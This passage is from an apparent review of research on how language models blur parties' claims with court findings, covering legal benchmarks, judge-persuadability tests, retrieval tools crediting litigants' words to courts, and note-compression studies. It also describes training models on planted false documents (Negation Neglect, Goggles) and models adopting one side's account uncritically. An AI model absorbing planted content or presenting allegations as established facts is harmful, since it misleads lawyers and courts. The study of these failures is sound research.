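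Lawyers need to check the transcript page itself, because made-up testimony can sound real. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), lawyers compared real deposition answers with answers from a simulated witness. One practising lawyer found the simulated answers more plausible in 30% of exchanges and the real ones in 20%, and had no preference in the rest. Invented testimony has also appeared in a murder appeal, which a later section covers.

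### When a model adopts one side's account

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle a client's story at a first legal consultation. For each of 461 Chinese and US court cases, legal experts wrote pairs of entries, one stating a fact as the client believes it and the other as the court's findings and reasoning support it. Of the 5,532 pairs, 3,800 concern disputed facts.

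A language model played the client and was given only the client's version. The model under test could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. It was not given the court's version, so it had to work out which parts of the client's story needed proof. Experts had checked that the undisputed facts were enough to discover or infer the problem with each disputed belief.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, though newer models have since replaced it. It scored 0.837 for covering the facts, but only 0.583 for carrying them into the memo in a form that fits the court record. It scored 0.934 for fidelity, which measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims. A memo can therefore be faithful to what the client said and still treat too much of it as true. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.000 for fidelity but 0.100 for handling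 the facts correctly. It accepted the client's theory of unpaid wages without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus.

Another model, Kimi-K2.6, questioned a client who gave short, evasive answers about an online report. It then wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated, rather than leaving the gaps in the client's answers open.

A model also loses marks for facts it leaves out, so the 0.583 does not directly measure upgrade errors. Language models did the grading. Legal experts agreed with 95.5% of the grading decisions they checked, but those decisions concerned the questions asked and the legal issues covered, not the facts.

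Models also accept claims from interested parties in non-legal settings. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, gave models records of sales calls and asked whether a deal was acceptable. In 31 cases, the sales representative's assurances contradicted the company's price list or installation policy. A model that read only the call transcript approved 29 of them, and approval rates across seven models ranged from 87% to 97%. The model had not seen the price list or policy, so this result shows that it accepted the representative's assurances, not that it ignored contrary evidence.

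A model can also put a claim under the wrong party's name. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype meant to help people decide disputes. Three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini) each sort a dispute under headings such as "facts agreed by both parties" and "arguments of the insurance company", and GPT-4o mini merges the results. In one case, the summary listed among the insurer's arguments that the driver had a valid licence and that the insurer had been told so in writing, though this was clearly the customer's argument. A model then rated it as a weak argument for the insurer, and the system picked the wrong side as stronger.

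In another case, about a stolen vehicle, the facts listed as "agreed" include the two sides' conflicting accounts of where and when the theft happened. A careful reader would notice the problem because the entries keep the words "claiming" and "contends", but a database that stored everything under that heading as agreed would lose the distinction between disputed and agreed facts.

Pawar and colleagues' scoring method could miss both errors. They compared each summary with sentences from the original decision, but they pooled the two sides' arguments, and pooled agreed facts with disputed points. Moving a statement from one party to the other, or from disputed to agreed, might not change the score.

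*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, comes closer to testing for upgrade errors. Thirteen models judged whether statements were true or false. Some of the false statements used language reserved for a judge, such as "the court finds that the facts are established". GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of 0.877 on these items and GPT-4o scored 0.664. The small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.882, so the task does not seem to require a very large model.

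This is encouraging, but only 25 of the 175 items concern the evidence in a newly filed case. The category also includes statements that offer an opinion on the law, which is a different fault. Many upgrade errors, such as the unattributed statement "Northfield knew in March", contain no judicial language.

### Predicting what a court will find

Liu's team has models state the facts of a case before a court has found them, a task the team calls legal fact prediction. The model receives the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence, and predicts the facts from them. A model then uses those predicted facts, along with the claims and evidence, to predict whether the court will fully support, partly support or reject each claim.

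The 657 Chinese cases cover ten kinds of civil dispute, including leases, inheritance and personal injury. Defendants submitted evidence in 387 of them. The table shows how accurately two models predicted the rulings from different inputs.

| Model and type of case | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Judge's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both sides submitted evidence | 50.91% | 49.39% | 52.02% |
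| GPT-4o, no evidence from the defendant | 50.31% | 54.67% | 61.53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both sides submitted evidence | 46.36% | 48.58% | 51.21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no evidence from the defendant | 57.63% | 58.72% | 64.49% |

Across the four general-purpose models, predicting the facts first raised average accuracy from 46.72% to 48.16%. This closed 38.5% of the small gap between accuracy with the evidence and accuracy with the judge's facts. Most of the gain came from cases where the defendant had submitted no evidence. GPT-4o did slightly worse with predicted facts when both sides had submitted evidence, the cases where a court has the most to resolve. Two small models specialised in law averaged 29.54% with predicted facts, close to guessing.

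The order of the evidence affected the predictions. When the defendant's evidence came last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 18.40% of cases. When the plaintiff's evidence came last, this fell to 1.84%. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.18% of cases. The models also tended to predict complete wins for the plaintiff more often as the plaintiff's exhibits increasingly outnumbered the defendant's, although more exhibits don't necessarily mean stronger evidence.

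The wording of the evidence lists may add to the difficulty, because each exhibit, like the restaurant tenant's chat record, comes with the party's own claim about what it proves. A model could mistake that claim for a description of the exhibit's contents.

These accuracy figures are for the predicted rulings, not the predicted facts. Liu and colleagues compared the predicted facts with the real ones by measuring how similar they were as text, and found that rulings were more accurate when the similarity was higher. But similar passages can have opposite meanings. "The tenant left before 7 July" and "The tenant had not left before 7 July" are nearly identical as text, yet a court could order the tenant to pay rent on one and not the other.

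Predicting a finding is also a different skill from recognising one. A model that recognises a finding reads what a court has already decided, so its answer can be checked against the record, whereas a model that predicts one has to guess how a judge will weigh the evidence. In March 2024, after the Rivera trial but before the decision, a model might have correctly predicted the judge's finding that the firm knew only from June. If it had written "the firm knew only from June" in a case summary that month, it would still have made an upgrade error, because no court had found this yet.

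Most research on predicting judgments avoids this problem by giving the model the facts as the court wrote them. But judges usually finish that account when they decide the case. By then they have chosen between conflicting versions of events, and they may have left out details that turned out not to matter. The model therefore receives part of the answer, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would do with the material available before trial.

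In the table, the judge's facts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but by only one point when both sides had submitted evidence. One would expect the opposite, since a judge's account settles more factual questions when the evidence conflicts. The published results do not explain the difference.

Using evidence instead of the judge's facts only partly removes the problem. Liu's team took the evidence lists from written judgments, so even the evidence-only test relied on descriptions that judges wrote afterwards. The DRAssist summaries also came from final decisions. A majority vote of its three models picked the winner in 80% of 104 Indian vehicle-insurance disputes, compared with 66% for always choosing the customer. Pawar and colleagues removed the outcome before asking for a prediction, but it was in the text given to the models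 that wrote the summaries and may have influenced what they included.

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2026) used 100 Chinese cases that included "case facts" as well as the complaint, defence and evidence. If those facts came from the judgments, a simulated court that received them would have the same advantage.

### Conflicting evidence and persuasive arguments

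When two witnesses disagree and no court has chosen between them, an accurate summary reports the conflict. Models may list the evidence on both sides and still pick one side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested models on factual claims outside law. The models listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict, which could be that the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims for which the correct answer was "conflicting". For 18 of these, it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 23 of its 33 one-sided verdicts on such claims. These counts cover only claims that the models got wrong, so they do not show how often the error occurs.

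*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a lawyer's skill could sway a model acting as judge. The study used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acting as advocates wrote 1,200 short arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases in 24,000 trials. In each trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side.

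The advocates argued both sides of each case equally often on average, so a judge that ignored their skill would choose each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that:

persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| / (2 × number of trials between them)

The result is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the most uneven pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

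Being persuaded is not necessarily a mistake, since these were hard legal questions and a good judge should respond to a good argument. But the models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments ranked it last. The graduates' judgments are not a firm standard, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

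Changing a decision because the arguments appear in a different order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning budget changed its decision in 18% of trials. Without any arguments, it had given its most common answer 97% of the time, so random variation probably explains only part of the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in 11% of trials, but chance could account for most or all of those changes, because it had given its most common answer only 92% of the time without arguments.

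The models were often easier to sway when given only one side's argument. Suttle and Lillis recorded each model's decision without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other party. Qwen3-32B with reasoning changed its decision in 93% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11%, but in 55% when the conversation also included its own earlier answer. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning changed its decision in 17% of trials without its earlier answer and 11% with it.

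These results don't directly show that models mistake arguments for established facts. Every judge received the same fixed account of the facts, and the advocates were told to stay faithful to it, so the arguments were mainly about how the law applied. In a real dispute such as Rivera's, the facts are contested too. A lawyer who gives a model only the plaintiff's brief gives it a one-sided account of what happened as well as a one-sided argument, and Suttle and Lillis tested only the effect of the argument.

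## Experiments on whether models keep claims separate from facts

In the legal tests, a model could fail because the law was difficult, the file was long or the account came from one side, so it is hard to tell how often it lost track of which statements were claims. Researchers outside law have studied this more directly, with short texts in which little varies except who makes a claim and how well others support it. Their experiments test whether a model keeps track of whether "the firm knew in March" is a claim or a fact when it reads the sentence, reports it and stores it for later use.

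### Reading a stated belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a set of test questions in 13 tasks about belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the model must say whether a statement is true. In another, it must say only whether the user believes the statement, as in this prompt, adapted from one of the benchmark's false statements:

> I believe that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Do I believe that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule? (A) Yes (B) No (C) Undeterminable

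The correct answer is (A), even if the history is wrong, because the question is about the user's belief. A legal equivalent would be "Does Rivera allege that Northfield knew in March?", where the answer is yes whether or not Northfield knew.

The team later put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), averages the results separately for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and for GPT-4o and later models. The newer group classified 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones correctly. Yet these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, because they tended to correct the user instead of answering. The older models were 38.6% less likely to do so.

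When the prompt said "Mary believes that" instead of "I believe that", the problem nearly disappeared in the newer models, which lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs. The older models lost 15.5%. Court records mostly report what other people claim ("Rivera alleges", "the engineer testified"), so this result is the more relevant one for law, and it is encouraging. Models from 2024 and 2025 could attribute a claim to the person who made it, at least in a single sentence, even when they could tell that the claim was false. A client who types "I believe my employer forged the contract" is closer to the first-person wording, which the models found harder. Affidavits are also in the first person, but their "I" is a witness and not the user, a combination that neither wording tests.

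### How the wording changes the result

Suzgun's team expressed first-person beliefs only with the verb "believe". *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested 18 wordings with the same 1,000 statements, half of them true, on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download). It measured how much more accurate the models were on true statements than on false ones. The average gap was 28 percentage points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were on average 14 points more accurate on the false statements.

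When the prompt said "I am 80% confident", the five largest models still confirmed at least 73% of false beliefs, and usually more than 90%. At "100% confident", their accuracy on false beliefs fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while their accuracy on true ones barely changed.

The models also differed widely. With "I believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 100% of true beliefs and 97% of false ones, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a more recent model, confirmed 94% and 33% respectively. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and a newer model is not necessarily better at this.

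To find out why the errors happened, Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 of the explanations that came with the answers. In about 43% of them, the answering model had checked whether the statement was true. For the crusade statement, for example, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule and that the pope was Urban II, then answered (B), as if the user had asked whether the statement was correct. On false statements, explanations that checked the facts led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

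That comparison alone can't show that fact-checking caused the errors, since some prompts that invite checking may also be harder. So Nguyen and Salim added a sentence to the prompt, either requiring the model to check the facts or telling it that checking was not its job. The table gives average accuracy on false statements.

| Wording of the belief | No added instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
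|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Suzgun's team concluded that models cannot reliably distinguish belief from fact, but Nguyen and Salim show that the ten models they tested often could, and that many of them answered a different question by default. One added sentence removed more than half of the errors for the most common wordings, though about one answer in five was still wrong. Nguyen and Salim did not test the large commercial models, which may behave differently.

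In most lawsuits a model has no outside knowledge of the disputed events, so it can't check an allegation against anything. The risk of misreporting testimony is greater when it conflicts with common knowledge. Suppose Northfield's manager swears that he was at a trade fair on Monday, 16 March 2022, but that date was a Wednesday. A summary that corrects the day misreports his testimony and hides a reason to doubt him. Asking a legal tool to summarise testimony "accurately" may encourage this, because the word could mean faithful to what the witness said or to what is true.

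### Labelling the sources behind news reports

KaBLE always names the believer at the start of the sentence, but in ordinary writing a source can come first, last or not at all. For *FactAppeal*, Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav (2025) collected 3,226 sentences from English-language news articles from 2020 to 2022. In each sentence, they or an assistant marked the words that state a fact, the words that name a source for it, and the type of source, such as a witness, an official, an expert or direct evidence. As in the Hong Kong collection of judgments, "fact" here includes claims that may be false.

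Their scheme has a category for witnesses, which most of the schemes for judgments lack, but it doesn't match how a court would use the word. One sentence, with the label "witness", cites Megan Chadwick, a witness to a shooting, who said that her husband saw a civilian bring down the gunman. A court would want to know whether she saw this herself or only heard it from her husband, and would normally want the husband to testify. The category for officials is a bigger problem because it covers anyone with legal, political or bureaucratic authority over the events. A prosecutor announcing charges and a judge announcing a finding would both seem to belong in it.

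The scheme does capture one distinction that lawyers care about, between evidence that someone made a statement and evidence that the statement is true. When a news report quotes Elon Musk saying that his Starship rocket will one day land on Mars, Mor-Lan and colleagues do not count him as a source for a fact, because the sentence only reports that he said it. In court, a witness's testimony that "he told me he had been paid" may likewise be good evidence that the man said so but poor evidence that anyone paid him.

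The team trained seven small models to add the labels. The best, Gemma 2 9B, reached a macro F1 of 0.73. It was good at separating factual claims that cite a source (F1 of 0.85) from those that don't (0.89), but much worse at identifying the type of source, with 0.57 for witnesses and 0.71 for officials. Another small model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.81 on witnesses. Witnesses are rare in the collection, so those scores rest on few examples. The labels also don't link each source to its own claim. In "the engineer said March, but her manager said May", a model could label both sources and both claims perfectly even if it couldn't match each claim to its source.

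### Reporting claims that nobody has confirmed

A model may identify a sentence as a claim and still present it as fact in its answer. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) tested this with news reports about fictional companies, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. The reports came from outlets in four publisher groups. Outlets in the same group had unrelated names, and only a separate ownership register showed each outlet's group.

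The instructions contained a confirmation rule. If *m* is the number of independent publisher groups reporting a claim, then:

a claim is established if *m* ≥ 2 and nobody has retracted it

Two outlets in one group count as a single source. Duggal and colleagues do not print a full prompt, but a shortened example in the same form might be:

> A claim is established only if two independent publisher groups report it. Do not use retracted claims. Register: the Harbour Post and the Daily Lantern belong to Group A. On 3 May the Harbour Post reported that Tarn Metals supplies Velmora. On 5 May the Daily Lantern reported the same. Who supplies Velmora?

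The right answer is "unconfirmed: Tarn Metals". If an outlet from another group reported the same thing on 8 May, the answer would be "Tarn Metals".

Duggal and colleagues gave each model the same cases in three forms: the reports and the register, a list of claims with the sources for each, and the same list with the status of each claim added. A program had already worked out that status by applying the rule, so the model did not have to. The researchers then counted how often each model made an unsupported assertion, which means presenting an unconfirmed claim as fact, relying on a retracted claim, or choosing an unconfirmed claim over a competing confirmed one.

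| Model | Reports and register | Claims listed with sources | Claims listed with status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 32.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 19.0% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion parameters | 53.7% | 67.0% | 5.0% |

These are percentages of the 300 cases, out of 500 in the test, in which an unsupported assertion was possible. In the middle column, where the three models had a list of claims with sources, they did no better than a program that ignored the rule and always asserted the best-supported claim on the list. That program would be wrong in 200 of the 300 cases (67%) and right in 60% of all 500, while the models were right in 57% to 59% of all 500.

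Surprisingly, the models made more errors with the tidy list than with the raw reports. This was partly because, with the list, they relied on the retracted claim in almost every case that had one. The list may have recorded retractions less plainly than a news report would, but it did contain the information, since a very small model that the team trained on 2,000 examples handled every retracted claim correctly in the same format. That small model had trouble judging whether sources were independent. It presented 71% of the claims from a single publisher group as established when it had the list, and 84% when it had the reports.

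The last column shows how much an explicit status helps, but the test made success easy. The status came from the same rule that defined the right answers, and the program deleted retracted claims from the list before the model saw it, so the model could hardly rely on them. The results still show that the models could follow a status label but mostly failed to work out the status themselves, even when given the rule.

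One of them, gpt-oss, also made the opposite error. When a claim was marked as unconfirmed, the model tended to answer "unknown" instead of stating the claim and saying it was unconfirmed. This avoided unsupported assertions but cut its overall accuracy to 86.4%. In a case summary, the same error would leave out Rivera's allegations because no court has ruled on them.

### Shared origins and retracted claims

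The confirmation rule does not apply in law, because agreement between two independent witnesses is not a judicial finding, and a judge may believe one witness over ten. A model that applied the rule to the Rivera file would make an upgrade error if a second engineer supported the first.

Whether sources are independent does matter in court records, though. Rivera's complaint alleges knowledge in March, a newspaper reports the complaint, and the judge's order on the motion to dismiss repeats the allegation. A search tool could return all three passages, which look like three sources but all come from the complaint. In the experiment, models often counted two outlets as two sources even though they had a register showing that both outlets had the same owner. In a case file, the reader has to work out the common origin from the documents.

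Retracted claims resemble vacated findings more closely, because in both cases a reader who finds only the original text gets the wrong answer. The right answer about a retracted claim is "unknown". Similarly, the right answer about the Rivera finding after the appeal is that no finding is in force.

But deleting the old statement, as the program did in the experiment, would work poorly for a court record, because someone may need to know what the judge found in April 2024, for instance to understand the appeal. The fuller design that Duggal and colleagues describe would keep a retracted claim with the dates between which it stood, so that questions about the past still get the old answer. They did not test that part of the design with retracted claims.

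A similar experiment tested updated facts in long chat histories, using 211 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. Adding dates to the retrieved messages raised the three large models' accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points. A more elaborate method, which grouped messages about the same thing and marked the latest as current, did no better than adding dates. It compared messages by text similarity and often failed to match messages about the same fact. On questions about an updated fact, it marked the latest relevant message as current only 23% of the time. An appeal ruling that refers only to "the finding in paragraph 31" would be hard to match to the original finding for the same reason.

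### What survives when a model shortens its notes

A program that uses a language model to work through a large case file can't process the whole file at once, so it writes notes and compresses them as they pile up. Words like "reportedly" are easy to cut because the claim still reads well without them. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the way a note expresses doubt affects how likely that doubt is to remain after compression.

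Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions each. The versions gave the same source and the same degree of certainty, either in brackets after the claim or on separate labelled lines. A model then had to compress the note along with seven unrelated ones to a total of 25 or 12 words. An invented prompt of this kind, using the Rivera case, would be:

> Shorten these eight notes to 25 words in total. Note 1: Northfield knew of the faulty guard in March (per Rivera's complaint; unverified). Note 2: ...

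In the other version, note 1 would have the claim on one line, "SOURCE: Rivera's complaint" on the next and "CERTAINTY: unverified" on a third. A model given only the shortened notes then had to classify the claim as presented as established, presented as qualified, or not mentioned.

Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30.3% of trials with the labelled lines and 14.4% with the brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. The gain of about 15 points was consistent across claims. Haiku did better with the labels on 37 of the 60 claims and better with the brackets on two. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test on Haiku again, and got almost exactly the same gain. Newer versions have since replaced both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

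For legal work, the most important outcome is an upgrade error, in which the model keeps a claim but drops the doubt attached to it. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims and 11% of the labelled ones as plain facts. It dropped about half of the claims entirely in each format.

Kwon also tried other wordings to find out what made the difference. Adding labels helped both models, but making the note longer without stating the doubt more plainly helped neither. Writing the doubt as a full sentence ("This came from Rivera's complaint. It is unverified.") helped Haiku a good deal and worked about as well as the labels overall. On Sonnet, full sentences were no better than a short phrase outside the brackets. The best format may therefore depend on the model, and anyone choosing one would have to test it. Another advantage of labels is that ordinary software can check whether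 someone has filled them in.

In a small trial, telling the model to repair its notes did not change the final result for any of the ten notes tested. A checking program flagged notes that no longer expressed uncertainty, and the model restored it in eight of the ten, usually in brackets, but the next round of compression removed it again.

The labels worked least well when sources disagreed. A single "source" line has to fit both sides of a dispute into one phrase, much as the brackets did. A lawsuit consists largely of such disputes. A note on the engineer's and the manager's conflicting testimony would need a separate line for each of them, a format that Kwon suggests but did not test. The certainty label would also need to change, because its values ("asserted", "hedged", "rumor" and "unverified") don't distinguish sworn testimony from an allegation, or either from a finding.

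These results apply when the notes must be very short. With looser length limits, the difference was small. Claude models also did most of the judging, on notes written by Claude models, although Kwon labelled 50 by hand and agreed with the judge on 43.

### What survives training

Training can also store a text in a model by slightly changing the model's numerical weights, which leaves no note to reread. A model trained on a complaint might retain the allegations but not the information that they came from a complaint.

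Research on deliberately false documents suggests that models can mistake claims for facts. Slocum and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues found that models come to believe false documents even when each one carries a clear warning. Mayne's team named the effect Negation Neglect, and *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) builds on both groups' work. In the best-known example of the effect, about 10,000 invented documents describe the singer Ed Sheeran winning the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and text before and after each one states that none of it happened. After training on these documents, a model asked who won the race is likely to name Sheeran.

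Penman repeated the test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on four sets of documents: the Sheeran story, an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists and 50 other inventions. The table gives the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
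| Documents with warnings | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Goggles, "this is fictional" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Goggles, "this is planted test content" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

The warnings made almost no difference. Yet Penman points out that models easily follow the same kind of warning when it is in the prompt with the document. As a possible explanation, Penman guesses that a short warning contributes very little to training compared with the long document it surrounds.

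Goggles is Penman's attempt to fix this. During training, each piece of text produces a set of small adjustments to the model's weights, called a gradient. Goggles is a separate small network that changes those adjustments before they take effect:

adjustment used = adjustment from the text + correction from Goggles

To learn useful corrections, Goggles needs an example of the right behaviour. Penman got this by telling the original model, in its prompt, that a document was fictional and recording how it then answered questions. The aim was for a second model, trained on the same document through Goggles and without any such prompt, to give similar answers. Penman measured the distance between the two with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

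loss = KL (questions about the document) + λ × KL (unrelated questions)

The first term of the loss trains the model to treat the document as fictional, and the second keeps its other answers unchanged. Penman gave them equal weight (λ = 1). The trained Goggles network also worked on documents it had never processed, and those documents needed no warnings. Scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

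In the "planted test content" version, the training also attributed the documents to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which in this scenario had planted them to test whether models absorb false claims. When the model rejected the story about the dentist, it named that origin 79% of the time, and it never did so when answering unrelated questions. A model can therefore learn a text's source along with its content, which is roughly what it would need to do to remember that a statement came from Rivera's complaint.

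Both versions teach the model that a text is false, but an allegation is only unproved. Penman did not try to teach a model that a matter is undecided, and a model trained to treat complaints as fiction would make downgrade errors whenever a court later upheld them. Each status also needs its own Goggles network, so a court file would need several, and training one took about 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Penman tested only one small model.

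We also don't know how far the result about warnings applies to real training data. News reports of a lawsuit often put "the plaintiff alleges" inside the sentences, while Penman's warnings came before and after the text. Famous lawsuits generate articles from both sides, but nothing in the Sheeran documents argued that he lost. The comparison is closer for the many allegations that get wide coverage when filed and little when a court rejects them. For now, a user who needs to know what a court found is safer giving the model the documents than asking it to remember them.

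### Features of court records that the experiments leave out

Some features of a lawsuit appear in at least one of these designs.

| Experiment | Identifies who made the claim | Includes conflicting accounts | Includes status that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs (Suzgun and colleagues; Nguyen and Salim) | Yes | No | No |
| News sources (Mor-Lan and colleagues) | Yes, but does not link sources to claims | Does not label them | No |
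| Confirmation rule (Duggal and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through retraction or later confirmation |
| Shortened notes (Kwon) | Yes | In a few claims | No |
| Training on false documents (Penman) | Only in the planted-content version | No | No |

None of these experiments includes statements made under oath. The witnesses in FactAppeal are people talking to journalists. The experiments therefore don't measure whether a model would treat a sworn statement differently from an unsworn one, or give the oath too much weight.

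The experiments also have no equivalent of a judge. The truth of a statement is a matter of general knowledge in KaBLE and depends on counting publishers in the confirmation experiment. A judicial finding has its status because the judge had the authority to decide the question, and it keeps that status even if the evidence looks weak to the reader. A model that is good at weighing evidence could do worse on legal records if it reported its own view of whether the firm knew instead of the judge's.

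These experiments also leave out assumed facts. Each claim in them comes with either its real source or no source. An accurate source label ("Judge's order, 2 May 2023") on the judge's assumption about March in the Rivera order would make an upgrade error more likely, because the reader would see a judge's name beside a plain statement of fact.

Most of these prompts are also short enough to fit on a page, with a claim's status given close to the claim. The ownership register comes closest to making the reader look up a status elsewhere, and the large models often failed to apply it even though it was in the same prompt. In a case file like Rivera's, a statement's status may be given pages away or in a later ruling by another court.

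## Errors in legal research tools and case summaries

When a lawyer asks a research tool about a case, the tool selects whose statements to repeat and how to introduce them, then returns a few paragraphs. Testing these answers is slow because someone has to open each cited case and compare it with the answer.

### An audit of three commercial tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, did this by hand for three products sold to US lawyers in 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three search a database before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The team also asked GPT-4 the same questions without a database.

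Of the 202 questions, 80 covered general legal research, including bar exam practice questions. Seventy depended on place or date, such as whether a court had since overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law that a good tool should correct. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not later drop the ones that the tools answered well. They ran the questions between 22 March and 27 May 2024.

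The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers real cases that a tool misreported as well as the invented cases that the word often refers to in everyday use. The team labelled answers that avoided the question or cited nothing "incomplete". One of three graders scored each answer, and a fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, rescored 48 of them. The two scores matched 85.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77.

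Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw's tool about 41% and Ask Practical Law AI 19%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in a third of its answers, and the other two in slightly more than one in six. The rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleadingly low because 62% of its answers were incomplete. Close to half of its direct answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

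The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't present these rates as estimates of how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

### Litigants' statements credited to the court

Magesh and colleagues report that legal research tools sometimes failed to distinguish a litigant's arguments from the court's own statements, and they give two examples, both from Westlaw's tool.

One error concerns *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 case about the online world Second Life. The tool wrote that the court "recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for digital content they created or owned there. The court had taken no such position. In the passage the tool cited, the judge was describing an announcement by the defendant, Linden: "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection".

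The original sentence names the speaker ("Linden") and has a clear attribution cue ("announced that") right beside the words the tool repeated, so the tool could have identified the speaker without knowing the case's procedural posture or any later ruling. Instead, it kept the object of the sentence and replaced Linden with the court. This is both a wrong-speaker error and an upgrade error, because it turned a company's announcement into a court's position on property rights. A quick check would miss the error, because the case is real, the citation is correct and the key words appear in the opinion.

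The other example is *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock*, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, decided in 2023. The defendant argued that section 3583 of the federal criminal code, which deals with supervised release after prison, was unconstitutional, and the court rejected the argument. Westlaw's tool presented the defendant's argument as the ruling, writing that the case had recognised the section as unconstitutional.

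That mistake may have another source. The Tenth Circuit's opinion also discusses *United States v. Haymond*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that one use of one subsection of 3583 was unconstitutional. The tool may have extended that ruling to the whole section and attributed it to the wrong court. Magesh and colleagues mention the two explanations in different parts of their article. A grader who reads only the tool's answer can tell that it is wrong, but not whether the tool confused the court with the defendant or with another court.

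The study gives no separate rate for errors of this kind. None of its four types of question covers what a court found about disputed events, so the study is better evidence about holdings than about findings of fact.

Magesh and colleagues describe ten of the Westlaw tool's errors in detail, and in five of them a court gets the credit for something that another actor said or decided. Besides *Bragg* and *Winter Rose Old Rock*, these are three cases in which the tool confused one level of court with another:

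- In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, a trial court refused to allow damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. The tool credited that view to the Alaska Supreme Court, which had reversed it.
- In *Doo v. Packwood*, a trial court found that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was unenforceable. The tool reported this as the result of the case, although the appeal court had reversed it.
- In *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, the tool gave the view of a panel of Ninth Circuit judges as that of the larger group of judges who overruled them.

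The researchers picked the ten examples as illustrations, so five out of ten does not estimate how often this happens. But these three cases resemble the vacated finding in the Rivera file.

A feature meant to protect lawyers may have made such errors harder to spot. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI tool often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag. If so, readers got the outdated rule without the link that would have shown them it was outdated.

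### Retrieval, reading and writing

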